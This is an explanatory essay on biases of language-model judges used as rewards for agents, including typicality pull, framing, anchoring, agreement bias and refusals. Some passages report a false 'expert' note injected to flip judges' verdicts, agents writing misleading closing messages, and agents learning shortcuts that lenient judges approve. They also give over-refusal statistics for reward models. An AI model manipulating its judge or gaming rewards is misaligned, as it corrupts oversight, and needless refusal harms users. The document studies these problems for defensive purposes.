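Kwon and colleagues also let ten people choose a style, such as polite or ambitious, and explain three examples of it. For each person, they trained one agent on those examples and another on the same examples with every yes and no swapped. People rated how well each agent matched their style on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the first an average of 3.72 and the second 1.56. With so few people this is only a pilot study, but it does show that swapping the answers moved the trained agents away from the chosen styles.

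### What an explanation adds

The Ultimatum Game shows how much these explanations matter. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, the agent, accepts or rejects the offer. If the agent rejects it, both get nothing. A player who only cares about money should accept any offer, but people often reject unfair ones. Kwon and colleagues defined several users whose preferences the agent might have to follow. One rejects anything under 30% of the money, and another rejects anything under 60%, including an even split.

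With ten labelled examples and no explanations, GPT-3 labelled new offers about as well as a small network trained on the same examples. With one example and an explanation, its accuracy stayed high. Removing the explanation lowered labelling accuracy by about 32 percentage points on average, and the trained agents' accuracy by about 29.

This drop isn't clear evidence of typicality pull, because the goal is ambiguous without the explanation. Suppose the one example shows a user who is glad to have rejected an offer of 25% of the money. That example fits a threshold of 30%, a threshold of 60%, and a rule of accepting only even splits, so no judge could reliably choose the right rule from it alone. The explanation helps largely by making the goal explicit.

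### Familiar games with unfamiliar payoffs

The evidence for a pull toward the familiar comes from the matrix games, in which two players each choose one of two actions and a table gives the payoffs. Kwon and colleagues used four textbook games, including Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and asked GPT-3 which of the four outcomes met an objective such as the greatest total welfare or equal rewards. They then scrambled the payoffs. In their usual version of Chicken, both players get 2 if both choose the first action. In the scrambled version, they get 2 each only if the first player chooses the first action and the second player chooses the second action.

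Stating the objective raised labelling accuracy by 48 percentage points over a prompt with no objective when the payoffs were in their usual places, and by 36 points when they were scrambled. The researchers suspect that GPT-3's training data included these games, usually with the same payoffs for each pair of actions, so the scrambled tables were less familiar. A model that relied only on the table in the prompt should have done equally well on both.

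This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers had tuned the wording of their prompt on one of the four games, which may have favoured the usual layout. GPT-3 also had trouble applying some objectives that it could define. It correctly defined a Pareto-optimal outcome as one where no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off, but agents trained on its labels for that objective reached only 75% accuracy, compared with 100% for total welfare or equality. The agents' task was easier than GPT-3's, because an agent needs to learn only one correct outcome, while GPT-3 got no credit if its list included a wrong one.

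With no objective in the prompt, GPT-3 chose outcomes almost at random and often invented payoffs. It had no strong default about which outcome to prefer, so the scrambling test shows the influence of a familiar set of facts more than that of a familiar goal. Most models probably do have a default preference about kitchens, however.

### Arithmetic in base 9

Researchers have tested more directly how strongly familiar rules influence a model by changing a task's rules and checking whether the model's answers change accordingly. These tests don't involve rewards or trained agents. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and a version of PaLM-2 on 11 such tasks. They also asked a simpler question about each altered rule to check that the model had understood the rule.

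| Task | Altered rule | Check of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Count in base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | Give the next number |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting places | Say where these pieces start |
| Complete a set of three cards in the game SET | The number of symbols must be neither all the same nor all different | Say whether a set is valid under each rule |
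| Write code that draws an object | Turn the drawing upside down or sideways | Add a line at what should be the top |

For example, 45 + 36 is 82 in base 9 but 81 in ordinary arithmetic. The models consistently did worse under the altered rules, although they usually still did better than chance. In arithmetic, some models' accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed checks that it understood the new rules, but often failed to apply them. In some drawings that should have been upside down, it put the line in the right place but drew the house upright.

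The models did better with unusual rules that were more common. All of them added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. In the guitar task, GPT-4 handled a popular alternative tuning better than rarer ones. Worked examples also helped, but even 16 of them did not close the gap with base 10 in bases 9, 11 and 16.

A larger model has learned the usual rules more thoroughly, so it may be worse at following such unusual ones. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. One winning task redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. Another asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", and a third asks the model to repeat a sentence that contains a typo. People find all of these easy. In most model families,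 larger models more often answered 3, wrote "fonder" and corrected the typo. GPT-4 did worse than guessing on the altered quotes. On the typos, performance fell more steeply with size in models tuned to follow instructions or to please human raters.

The contest also included questions with the word "not" added, such as one asking what a beagle is not a type of. Small models answered these roughly at random, while many of the larger ones did worse than random because they answered as if the "not" weren't there. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a model learns to do the familiar task first and the altered one only later, if at all. In between, like the good judge of tidy kitchens, the model is confidently wrong.

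*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped (2022)* had already reported evidence that the decline can reverse. On six of the contest's eleven tasks, accuracy fell with model size and then rose again in sufficiently large models. With one worked example in the prompt, accuracy on every task either followed this pattern or stayed flat.

### Do newer models still do this?

The models in those tests are now old, but newer ones make similar mistakes. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 well-known riddles and changed a few words in each so that the trick disappeared. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and no trick is needed. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 84.9% of the originals but only 50.7% of the altered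 versions. A hundred people solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions.

About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. Memorization seems to be part of the cause. Given the first 40% of each original riddle, models could complete up to 43% of them almost word for word, and the better a model had memorized a riddle, the less likely it was to solve the altered version. The altered riddles still include the question "How is this possible?", which hints at a trick, but it didn't mislead most people. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop in accuracy.

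None of the models in this test used an extended reasoning mode, and the evidence on whether more reasoning would have helped is mixed. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) wrote 164 altered mathematics problems and puzzles for *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. In one puzzle, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model interpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and worked out the famous Fibonacci sequence of breeding rabbits instead. Another prompt stated that the problem was not the well-known Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and the model treated the statement as a typo.

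Jang and colleagues separated understanding from obedience by having another language model check whether the early part of each solution showed understanding of the altered condition. They then measured accuracy only on the solutions that passed this check.

| Altered competition problems (AIME) | Took in the condition | Correct when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model | 75.6% | 59.1% |
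| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | 81.8% | 49.2% |

The reasoning model detected the condition slightly more often but applied it less often. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. But the solutions also show that as reasoning models' reasoning grew longer, the text drifted toward the solution to the original problem. A judge that writes a long analysis before comparing two kitchens could therefore start by assessing them against the film crew's request and end up assessing them on cleanliness.

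Two other papers report similar results. *Inverse IFEval (2025)* tested leading models on eight kinds of counter-intuitive instruction and found that they often kept to habits from their training. The examples in *Rethinking RL Evaluation (2025)* show fine-tuned models ignoring a stated premise and using what they had memorised instead.

These errors do more harm to a reward when they keep falling on the same comparisons. Random errors largely cancel out over many labels, but a judge that is always wrong about the same pairs of kitchens will teach the agent the wrong thing about them. The riddle results look more like consistent errors, since how well a model remembered a riddle helped predict whether it would fail on the altered version.

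### Why tuned models give stock answers

Training text isn't the only source of the pull, because the people who rate answers during chat tuning also seem to prefer familiar ones. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is easy to process and tend to believe it more. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias and model a rater's reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

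r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · ln π₀(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, π₀ is the probability that a base model gives it, and ε is noise. The weight α measures typicality bias. If α is above 0, raters prefer the more typical of two equally good answers.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness rating, and measured how well the difference in typicality predicted which answer people found more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful. Some of this effect may reflect real quality, because the more typical of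 two correct answers may also be clearer.

On four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time. GPT-4 labeled one of these datasets, so the tendency to prefer more probable answers isn't limited to human raters. However, these comparisons did not control for correctness.

Putting the rater's reward into the formula for penalised training, where β is the influence of the reward, gives the tuned model's probabilities:

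π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + αβ) · exp(β · r_true(x, y))

If two answers are equally good, they differ only in the first factor. Its exponent is above 1 whenever α is above 0, so the answer that was already more common becomes even more likely relative to the other. Zhang and colleagues call this a tie-breaker, and it matters most where many answers are equally good, as with jokes and stories.

The size of the effect depends on answer length. The estimate of α uses the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so for ten-token answers α falls from 0.57 to 0.057. Suppose a base model gives one ten-token answer 60% of the time and an equally good ten-token answer 40%. At β = 10 the exponent is 1.57, and the first answer's share rises to 65%. At β = 100 the exponent is 6.7, and the share rises to 94%. With 100-token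 answers, the share rises only to 65% even at β = 100. Typicality bias alone may therefore explain stock short answers better than stock long ones.

Not all tuning reduces variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs (2026)* found that training on example answers can bring a model's variety closer to that of the examples, whether it started with less or more. But it also notes that collecting more preferences doesn't remove a bias the raters share.

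The formula describes what a tuned model writes, and Zhang and colleagues did not test models as judges of agents. A judge that answers only "the first" or "the second" can hardly use stock phrases, but many judges write an analysis first. A model that writes reward code also has to define "ransacked". If its definition is always three open drawers and a fallen chair, the robot may learn only that arrangement, even if the crew would be just as happy with others.

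One remedy is to ask a model for several answers with their probabilities instead of for one answer, as Zhang and colleagues do. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. The film crew's designer could ask for five descriptions of a ransacked kitchen this way and check that the reward is high for all of them.

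### A kitchen for the burglary scene

The film crew can test the judge before the robot moves anything. They need captions for at least four kitchens: a tidy one, one with the mess a cook leaves, one that has been searched, and one that has been wrecked. The crew wants the searched kitchen most. They like the wrecked one less because they need the same plates for the next take, and they have no use for the other two. Given this ranking, each change to the prompt should have a particular effect on the reward.

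| Change to the prompt | What should happen to the reward |
|---|---|
| "Get the kitchen ready" becomes "Get the kitchen ready for the burglary scene" | The searched kitchen should overtake the tidy one |
| "Ransacked" becomes "burgled" | Very little |
| Add "we need the same plates for the next take" | The wrecked kitchen should lose ground to the searched one |
| Add "the burglars wanted a letter" | Open drawers should gain more than an emptied fridge |
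| Add an example with an explanation, such as "No, because dirty dishes only show that someone has cooked" | The searched kitchen should pull further ahead of the cook's mess |

The explained example is probably the most valuable change. When Kwon and colleagues varied the prompt for a "stubborn" negotiator, accuracy fell from 97% to 91% with synonyms for "stubborn", to 93% with different sample negotiations, and to 79% with different explanations or none. A general hint can be enough for an ordinary goal, such as more gold or more fighting in Motif's prompts, but the crew's goal is unusual for a kitchen.

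If the searched kitchen doesn't rank first, the crew should check whether the judge has misunderstood the request. They can keep the same prompt and ask a simpler question, as Wu and colleagues did with altered rules, such as which kitchen looks as if burglars have been there. A wrong answer suggests a problem with the wording or the captions. If the answer is right but the judge still scores the tidy kitchen higher, the cause is typicality pull, unless the judge is lowering the searched kitchen's score because the scene looks harmful.

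The reversal test for priors measures how strongly a judge favours its default. Suppose the reward for the searched kitchen is 1 higher than for the tidy one when the prompt says "ransacked", and 5 lower when it says "spotless". The judge's default is the average of these two gaps, −2, which favours tidiness, and the effect of the instruction is 3. If explained examples change the gaps to 3 and −7, they raise the effect of the instruction to 5 but leave the default at −2.

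Changing the role in the prompt might reduce the default itself. A ransacked kitchen is a strange result for a household robot but an ordinary one for a set dresser, who arranges objects on a film set. The tests with guitar tunings and number bases suggest that models follow an unusual rule better if it is common somewhere. The designer could therefore tell the judge that it is assessing a set dresser's work, then measure both gaps again.

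Comparing only the tidy kitchen with the fully searched one can miss a problem with partly searched kitchens. Let x be the share of the drawers that the robot empties. Suppose the instruction adds 4x to the reward and the bias toward ordinary kitchens subtracts 3x², because each extra drawer looks stranger than the last. The reward is 0 for a tidy kitchen and 1 for a fully searched one, so the judge passes the test. But the reward is highest, at about 1.33, when x is two thirds, so the robot will learn to leave a third of the drawers shut. If better explanations raised the instruction's effect to 6x, the reward would be highest when the robot emptied every drawer. The captions should therefore include partly searched kitchens.

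As a final check, the designer can train two agents, preferably in simulation. One learns from the crew's explained examples and the other from the same examples with each yes and no swapped, as in the pilot study of negotiators. Crew members then rate the resulting kitchens without knowing which agent produced them. If both agents leave the kitchen tidy, the examples are not overcoming the default. If the agents differ but the crew still has to empty the last few drawers by hand, the examples are influencing the robot but not fully overcoming the default.

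## Human errors of judgment in the reward

A judge can understand the goal and still compare two behaviours badly. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated norm, so calling a verdict biased requires saying what an unbiased one would be. A language model may have learned some human biases from people's writing. Other errors seem to come from how it processes a prompt.

| Bias | What the judge does | Norm | Likely origin |
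|---|---|---|---|
| Relative value | Rates an option by how it compared with its neighbours | Choose the option with the higher average payoff | People do this too |
| Framing | Changes its verdict when only the wording changes | The same facts get the same verdict | People do this too |
| Anchoring | Moves its score toward one it has already seen | The score depends only on the behaviour | People do this too |
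| Confirmation | Sides with an earlier opinion against its own evidence | The evidence decides | People do this too |
| Agreement | Approves failed attempts | The verdict matches whether the agent completed the task | Unclear, perhaps chat tuning |
| Order | Favours an option for its place in the prompt | Swapping the options doesn't change the verdict | Mostly the machine |

The last column is the least certain, because a person and a model can make the same mistake for different reasons.

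### Slot machines and their neighbours

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, gave four chat models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral) five choice tasks adapted from studies of people. In one task, eight slot machines come in four fixed pairs, with average payouts of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. In each of 60 rounds, the model chooses between the two machines in a pair and then sees what both paid. The model is then tested on every possible pair, without feedback. The stated goal is to win as much money as possible, so the correct choice is the machine with the higher average payout.

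The $18 machine usually pays more than the machine it is paired with, while the $33 machine usually pays less than its partner. GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mixtral strongly preferred the $18 machine to the $33 one when the prompt stated how the two payouts in each round compared. In a version with only two pairs, GPT-4 chose the $21 machine over the $18 one only once in 57 tries. People make this kind of mistake too, but they have to remember the payouts, whereas the models had the whole record in the prompt and could have averaged it.

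The journal version, *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025), reports the effect of the added comparisons. Averaged over all tasks and models, the comparisons raised accuracy on the original pairs from 74.6% to 81.5% but lowered it on the later test from 77.1% to 73.4%. In the task with eight machines, a perfect player would pick the machine with the better record against its partner in 62.5% of test choices. The models picked it in 72.1% with a neutral prompt and 92.6% with comparisons. The bias toward such machines was significant in two of the five tasks with the neutral prompt and in four with comparisons.

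A simple formula describes the models' choices fairly well:

v = (1 − ω) · absolute + ω · relative

The value the model appears to give a payout is v. The absolute term places the payout between 0 and 1 on the range of all payouts seen so far, and the relative term places it on the range of that round alone. Using the average payouts, the $18 machine has an absolute value of 0.14 and a relative value of 1, while the $21 machine has values of 0.29 and 0. The two machines tie when ω is 0.125. The average fitted ω was 0.11 with the neutral prompt and 0.26 with comparisons, so the comparisons are enough to reverse this choice. Preferring $18 to $33 requires an ω above 0.42, so either relative value counted for more than average in that task or something else contributed to the preference. Another factor may be that payouts confirming a model's earlier choice changed its estimates about three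 times as much as payouts contradicting it.

The effect doesn't require chat tuning. Hayes and colleagues ran the task on Gemma 7B, a base model, which chose the machine with the better record 61% of the time with the neutral prompt and 91% when the prompt included comparisons. The share of units in its last layer that tracked relative value rose from 3% to 72%, while the share tracking absolute value fell from 19% to 2%. These results are consistent with an error learned from human text, but also with the model simply counting the sentences in which a machine came out ahead. In earlier work by the same researchers, telling models to estimate the expected payouts before choosing almost removed the bias.

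These experiments measure models' own choices rather than a reward, but a judge that scores an agent's attempts in batches faces a similar problem. Suppose that early in training, a delivery robot delivers 3 of 10 parcels in most runs and 6 in one. Later, it delivers 9 in most runs and 8 in one. A judge that rates each run against its batch may score the 6 above the 8. Preference labels have the same problem if every comparison stays within a batch, because then no label connects the 6 with the 8 and the fitted gap between them is arbitrary. The designer should include some pairs from different batches.

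### The same odds in different words

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. They gave each decision four different probabilities and described each probability in two equivalent ways, such as an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of not succeeding. They asked seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Because the odds are the same, a model should give the same advice for both descriptions.

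The answer changed in 32.4% of cases when the prompt mentioned failure instead of success, with rates ranging from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Direct reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the success wording to "no" under the failure wording. The models also rated the same action 0.29 points riskier on a 1-to-5 scale under the failure wording, and the difference was largest when success was unlikely. In a smaller test, converting the probabilities to a standard form first cut the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%.

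If caption judges behave the same way, framing will mostly switch their answers between a preference and "neither", which still changes the reward.

*More or Less Wrong* (2025) found that framing words steer models' comparisons of plain numbers, even though the wording doesn't affect whether the right answer is "more", "less" or "equal". Sensitivity to wording is easier to defend where the wording can carry information. For example, a doctor who mentions failure may be giving a warning.

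A number in the prompt is enough to anchor a judge's score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines earlier scores that stay in a judge's context, for instance as a tag on a revised text. An agent's designer could create the same situation by scoring many attempts in one conversation. If the judge gave its own assessment a weight of 70% and the previous score 30%, an attempt worth 4 would get 3.4 after a score of 2 and 4.3 after a score of 5. Starting a new conversation for each attempt removes the anchor.

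### Judges that approve too much

Judging a whole trajectory, the record of everything an agent saw and did, gives a model more chances to go wrong. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) had multimodal models judge about 1,300 trajectories of agents using websites and desktop programs. The models labeled each trajectory a success, a partial success or a failure, and the researchers counted partial successes as failures. They checked these labels against the verdict of a script with access to the final state of the website or computer.

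The judges recognised most successes but also approved many failures, a tendency Andrade and colleagues call agreement bias. They also tested a remedy in which the model first describes what good behaviour would look like, given only the task and the opening screenshot, and then judges the trajectory against that description.

| Judge | Failures detected | With the description first | Successes recognised | With the description first |
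|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 78% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

Stronger judges were less lenient, but all 14 model configurations showed the bias. Taking a majority vote over eight answers barely helped, because a wrong approval was often the model's most likely answer. The judges also wrote reasons for their wrong verdicts. For example, one approved an agent that was told to buy the cheapest product of some kind but bought the first search result without sorting by price.

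Some of the scripts were also lenient, accepting the first search result if it happened to be the cheapest, so part of the drop in recognised successes comes from the improved judge being stricter than the norm. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) cites AgentRewardBench, which compared 12 judges with expert labels and found that judges overestimate web agents' success and rule-based checks underestimate it.

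The cause of agreement bias is uncertain. Andrade and colleagues point to limits of pretraining and to human feedback, which can train a model to confuse what is true with what satisfies a rater. The bias appeared even when the judge and the agent came from different model families, so it isn't just a judge's preference for its own model's work.

### A false note from an expert

A judge can be swayed by suggestion even when it has tools to check the result. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, let four models run code, query databases and inspect files before judging an agent's work. They then added one false sentence stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the trajectory and reached the opposite verdict. With that sentence added, a judge reversed up to 40% of the verdicts it had previously got right, as determined by a deterministic check of the result.

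In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived but still failed the agent. In 67% to 75% of the harmful changes for the two Claude models in the study, the judge likewise reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. An expert's opinion is normally evidence and deserves some weight, but it shouldn't outweigh a direct count of the rows.

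Notes that asserted a failure had much more effect than notes that asked the judge to check for one, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". False notes of failure also did more damage than false notes of success on four of the five datasets. This may be compatible with agreement bias, though it seems to conflict with it, because Brown and colleagues counted only verdicts that were right without the note. If a lenient judge already approves most doubtful failures, the failures it still detects are blatant, and a false note of success is unlikely to change those verdicts.

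### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A judge's bias changes the policy only if it still favours one behaviour over another when the verdicts are averaged. Order effects are the easiest to remove, by randomizing which behaviour comes first. Suppose two behaviours are equally good and the judge picks whichever comes first 70% of the time. Behaviour a gets 70% of the votes when it is first and 30% when it is second. Random order brings its average to 50%, so the fitted reward gap is ln(0.5/0.5), or 0.

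If one behaviour is better, presenting the pair in random order preserves the ranking but shrinks the fitted gap. Suppose the true gap is 2 and the order effect adds or subtracts 0.85. The better behaviour then wins 94.5% of comparisons when shown in the favoured position and 76% when shown in the other. The average is about 85%, which gives a fitted gap of 1.75. A fixed order is more dangerous, because a designer who always lists the newest behaviour first will accidentally reward novelty.

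*Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) trains agents on preference labels from a language model, which compares each pair in both orders. The method discards pairs with inconsistent answers, because counting them as ties harmed the reward model early in training.

How much a designer still needs this precaution depends on the judge. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), the smallest of three PaLM 2 models chose the same position after a swap 56% of the time, and the largest did so 18% of the time. Such a strong dependence on size suggests that the bias comes more from the model's limits than from the habits of human writers, although people show order effects too. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for five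 models from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two older models. Order bias is still a problem with images. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B differed by 34.6 percentage points depending on the order of the two pictures.

Lukassen and colleagues also found that an error that looks human need not come from human text. They told judge models that most people preferred the worse answer. Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, but two models built on it to return probabilities instead of text changed 26 and 27. Either the later training or the new output format made those two more likely to follow the majority.

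Randomizing the order of captions doesn't remove framing bias, because each caption keeps its wording in either position. Suppose one caption reads "8 of 10 delivered" and another reads "2 of 10 lost". If the judge picks the "delivered" caption 70% of the time, the fitted reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, even though the outcomes are identical.

The robot learns from this only if the wording depends on what it does. If the captioning program picks a wording at random, every behaviour gets both and the effect averages out. But suppose the program counts deliveries when the robot returns by the front gate, and losses when it returns through the depot, where staff log missing parcels. Returning by the gate then earns a bonus of 0.85. If each extra parcel is worth 0.5, delivering 8 and returning by the gate earns 0.35 more than delivering 9 and returning through the depot. The user would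 rather have the ninth parcel, so the bonus distorts the reward. The simplest fix is to put all captions into one form, such as "8 delivered, 2 lost".

An agent that writes part of what the judge reads can control the framing. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* mentions work on confident closing messages that mislead judges about failed tasks. If the agent is a language model and the penalty for drifting from its starting policy has a weight of 0.1, training raises the 7-to-3 odds behind the 0.85 gap to the tenth power. If two messages were equally likely at the start, the favored one becomes about 4,800 times as likely as the other.

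Averaging does not remove agreement bias when the bias favours particular failures, as in the example of the toy held above the towel. Suppose that buying the first search result takes 3 steps and the judge approves it 80% of the time, while sorting by price takes 6 steps and the judge approves it 94% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected discounted reward is 0.8 × 0.9³, or 0.58, for the shortcut and 0.94 × 0.9⁶, or 0.50, for sorting, so the agent will learn to stop sorting.

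These are calculations, and the experiments behind them stop short of a trained policy. Hayes and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues measured models' answers, while Brown and colleagues and Lukassen and colleagues measured verdicts. Andrade and colleagues came closest, because they let the judge influence agents at work:

| Setting | Without a judge | With the ordinary judge | With the description first |
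|---|---|---|---|
| Web tasks | 45% | 46% | 54% |
| Desktop tasks | 22% | 24% | 27% |
| Simulated robot assembling a stand and hanging a tool | 24% | 16% | 32% |

The judge sent the web and desktop agents written feedback and told the robot when to plan again. None of this changed the agents' weights, so the results show that lenient feedback failed to correct behaviour, but they don't show a policy learning from it. Each robot figure comes from only 50 attempts, so the drop from 24% to 16% is a difference of four attempts.

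Researchers use such judges as rewards. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a method called DigiRL used a vision-language model's verdict as the reward when training agents to operate devices, and that these agents did substantially better than agents trained on examples alone. An improvement in overall success doesn't show which of the judge's mistakes the agents learned. To test whether they learned its framing bias, an experimenter could train two groups of delivery robots in the same simulator, swapping which gate produces which wording for the second group. If the second group preferred the opposite gate, the framing would be the cause.

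### When the user makes the same mistake

If the user would also choose "8 of 10 delivered" over "2 of 10 lost", one could object that the reward should score the first description higher, since its purpose is to match the user's preferences rather than a textbook norm. This objection has some force, because a norm such as maximising payoffs matters here only if the user accepts it.

But what people choose in the moment can differ from what they endorse on reflection. If a user sees both captions and learns that they describe the same run, the user will probably say that the choice doesn't matter. A reward that still scores the captions differently departs from the user's own standard. The slot machines are a clearer case because the task's stated goal is to win as much money as possible. A person who picks the $18 machine over the $33 one has made a mistake about their own goal, and would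 be unlikely to want an agent with a perfect record of the payouts to repeat it.

People sometimes keep a preference even after the possible error in it is explained to them. The owner of a racing robot, for example, may prefer winning a slow race to coming second in a fast one, even after seeing the times. Rank is then part of the objective, and a judge is correct to value each result relative to those around it. Moral choices can be harder to settle this way, since many people still judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by failing to act.

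Even a user who wants the reward to match their momentary choices needs a judge whose bias is the same size as their own. If the user picks the "delivered" caption 55% of the time, the matching reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. The judge's gap of 0.85 is more than four times as large. With each parcel worth 0.5, this user would prefer 9 parcels described as "1 of 10 lost" to 8 described as delivered, but the judge would give the 8 a higher reward.

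## Caution and moral judgment from chat models

Many games let a player kill, steal and lie, and users who want an agent to win usually don't object. The chat model that judges the agent may still rate these moves poorly, because its developer tuned it to avoid harm. *Llama 2* (2023) describes such tuning for the model that labelled Motif's NetHack messages. Meta collected over a million comparisons from people who used its guidelines to judge pairs of answers. It wanted answers to be safe as well as helpful, since an answer such as instructions for making a bomb could be helpful but unsafe.

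Suppose an agent has to get past a guard to win, and the model compares "You attack the guard" with "You wait by the gate". The model's caution could lower the attack's reward in three ways.

| Effect | The model's label | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | None, or "neither" | Count missing and "neither" labels for each type of event |
| Marking down harmful-sounding acts | Waiting, because attacking is violent | Replace the guard with something that can't be hurt |
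| Preference for inaction | Waiting, because the agent does nothing | Change the scene so that waiting causes the harm |

### What refusals do to the reward

A "neither" label counts as half a vote for each option. If p is the predicted probability that the attack is preferred, each such label adds −½(ln p + ln(1 − p)) to the loss that fitting minimises.

Suppose the model prefers the attack in 40% of comparisons, answers "neither" on moral grounds in the other 60%, and never prefers waiting. The average loss is then

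−[0.4 ln p + 0.6 · ½(ln p + ln(1 − p))] = −[0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p)]

which is lowest at p = 0.7. The fitted reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If the model had answered every time as it did in the 40%, p would have approached 1 and the gap would have been much larger.

The attack still scores higher than waiting, but it can now rank below another event. For example, the agent might also be able to open a chest, which the model prefers to waiting in 90% of comparisons. It answers "neither" in the rest, so the chest gets 95% of the votes. Between the attack and the chest, the model again prefers the attack in 40% of comparisons and answers "neither" in 60%. The model treats a second idle event, pacing, just like waiting. If every pair of events is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the events by their average share of the votes. The attack averages 70% and the chest averages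 (95 + 95 + 30)/3, or 73%. The reward therefore ranks the chest above the attack, although the model never preferred the chest when comparing the two.

Some refusals contain no label. When Motif's program found no label in the model's answer, it prompted the model again, and it deleted the pair if the second answer had no label either. Klissarov and colleagues got a usable answer around 90% of the time with most prompts. They don't report how many of the failures were moral refusals, and some may have been formatting errors.

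Deleting refusals does little harm if they are unrelated to what the model would have answered. In the first example, the remaining 40% of labels all favour the attack, so the gap is as large as it should be. But a model may refuse mainly when it would have to endorse violence. Suppose it would choose the attack in 80 of 100 comparisons and waiting in 20, but refuses in 72 of the 80. Deletion leaves 8 labels for the attack and 20 for waiting, a gap of −0.92. Counting the refusals as half votes gives 44 to 56, a gap of −0.24. Both methods now rank waiting above the attack, and the gap is larger with deletion.

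If the chat model refuses every comparison that involves a certain message, the reward model's score for that message depends on what it learned from similar ones. Motif's reward model processes text character by character and gives "You kill the newt!" one of its highest scores. It might well give "You kill the shopkeeper!" a high score too, so refusing comparisons about killing shopkeepers could end up encouraging the agent to kill them.

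Newer models also refuse to answer some moral questions. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally declined to answer a dilemma on the grounds that an AI has no moral preferences, and the researchers then sent a standard follow-up asking for one of the options. A designer can do the same with captions, but should record which labels came from the second attempt, since pressing a model for an answer may change which option it picks.

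### Acts that sound harmful

Despite its chat tuning, Llama 2 favoured some violence in NetHack. With Motif's usual prompt, the highest-scoring messages included killing a newt, a cave spider and a grid bug, while the lowest included kicking a kitten and attacking a character called Sneem, so the labels depended on the victim and not just on violent words. But the prompt gave killing monsters as an example of good play, and Klissarov and colleagues had replaced Llama 2's default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a request) with one in which they asked for an honest judge of "good gameplaying". Either of these might have reduced the model's caution, so a designer who keeps the default system prompt could get different labels.

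Reward models for chatbots have sometimes judged requests by how dangerous they sound rather than how dangerous they are. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), a reward model trained only on questions meant to provoke harmful answers often mistook helpfulness for harmfulness. *RewardBench* (2024) tested reward models on prompts that a chatbot should refuse and on prompts that only sound harmful, such as a question about killing a computer process. StableLM 2 12B Chat favoured refusal on 91.6% of the harmful prompts but favoured an answer on only 56.8% of the harmless ones, so designers can't assume that a cautious reward model is accurate. Another model, built by RLHFlow on Llama 3 8B, scored about 96% on both, which shows that over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, was already avoidable in 2024.

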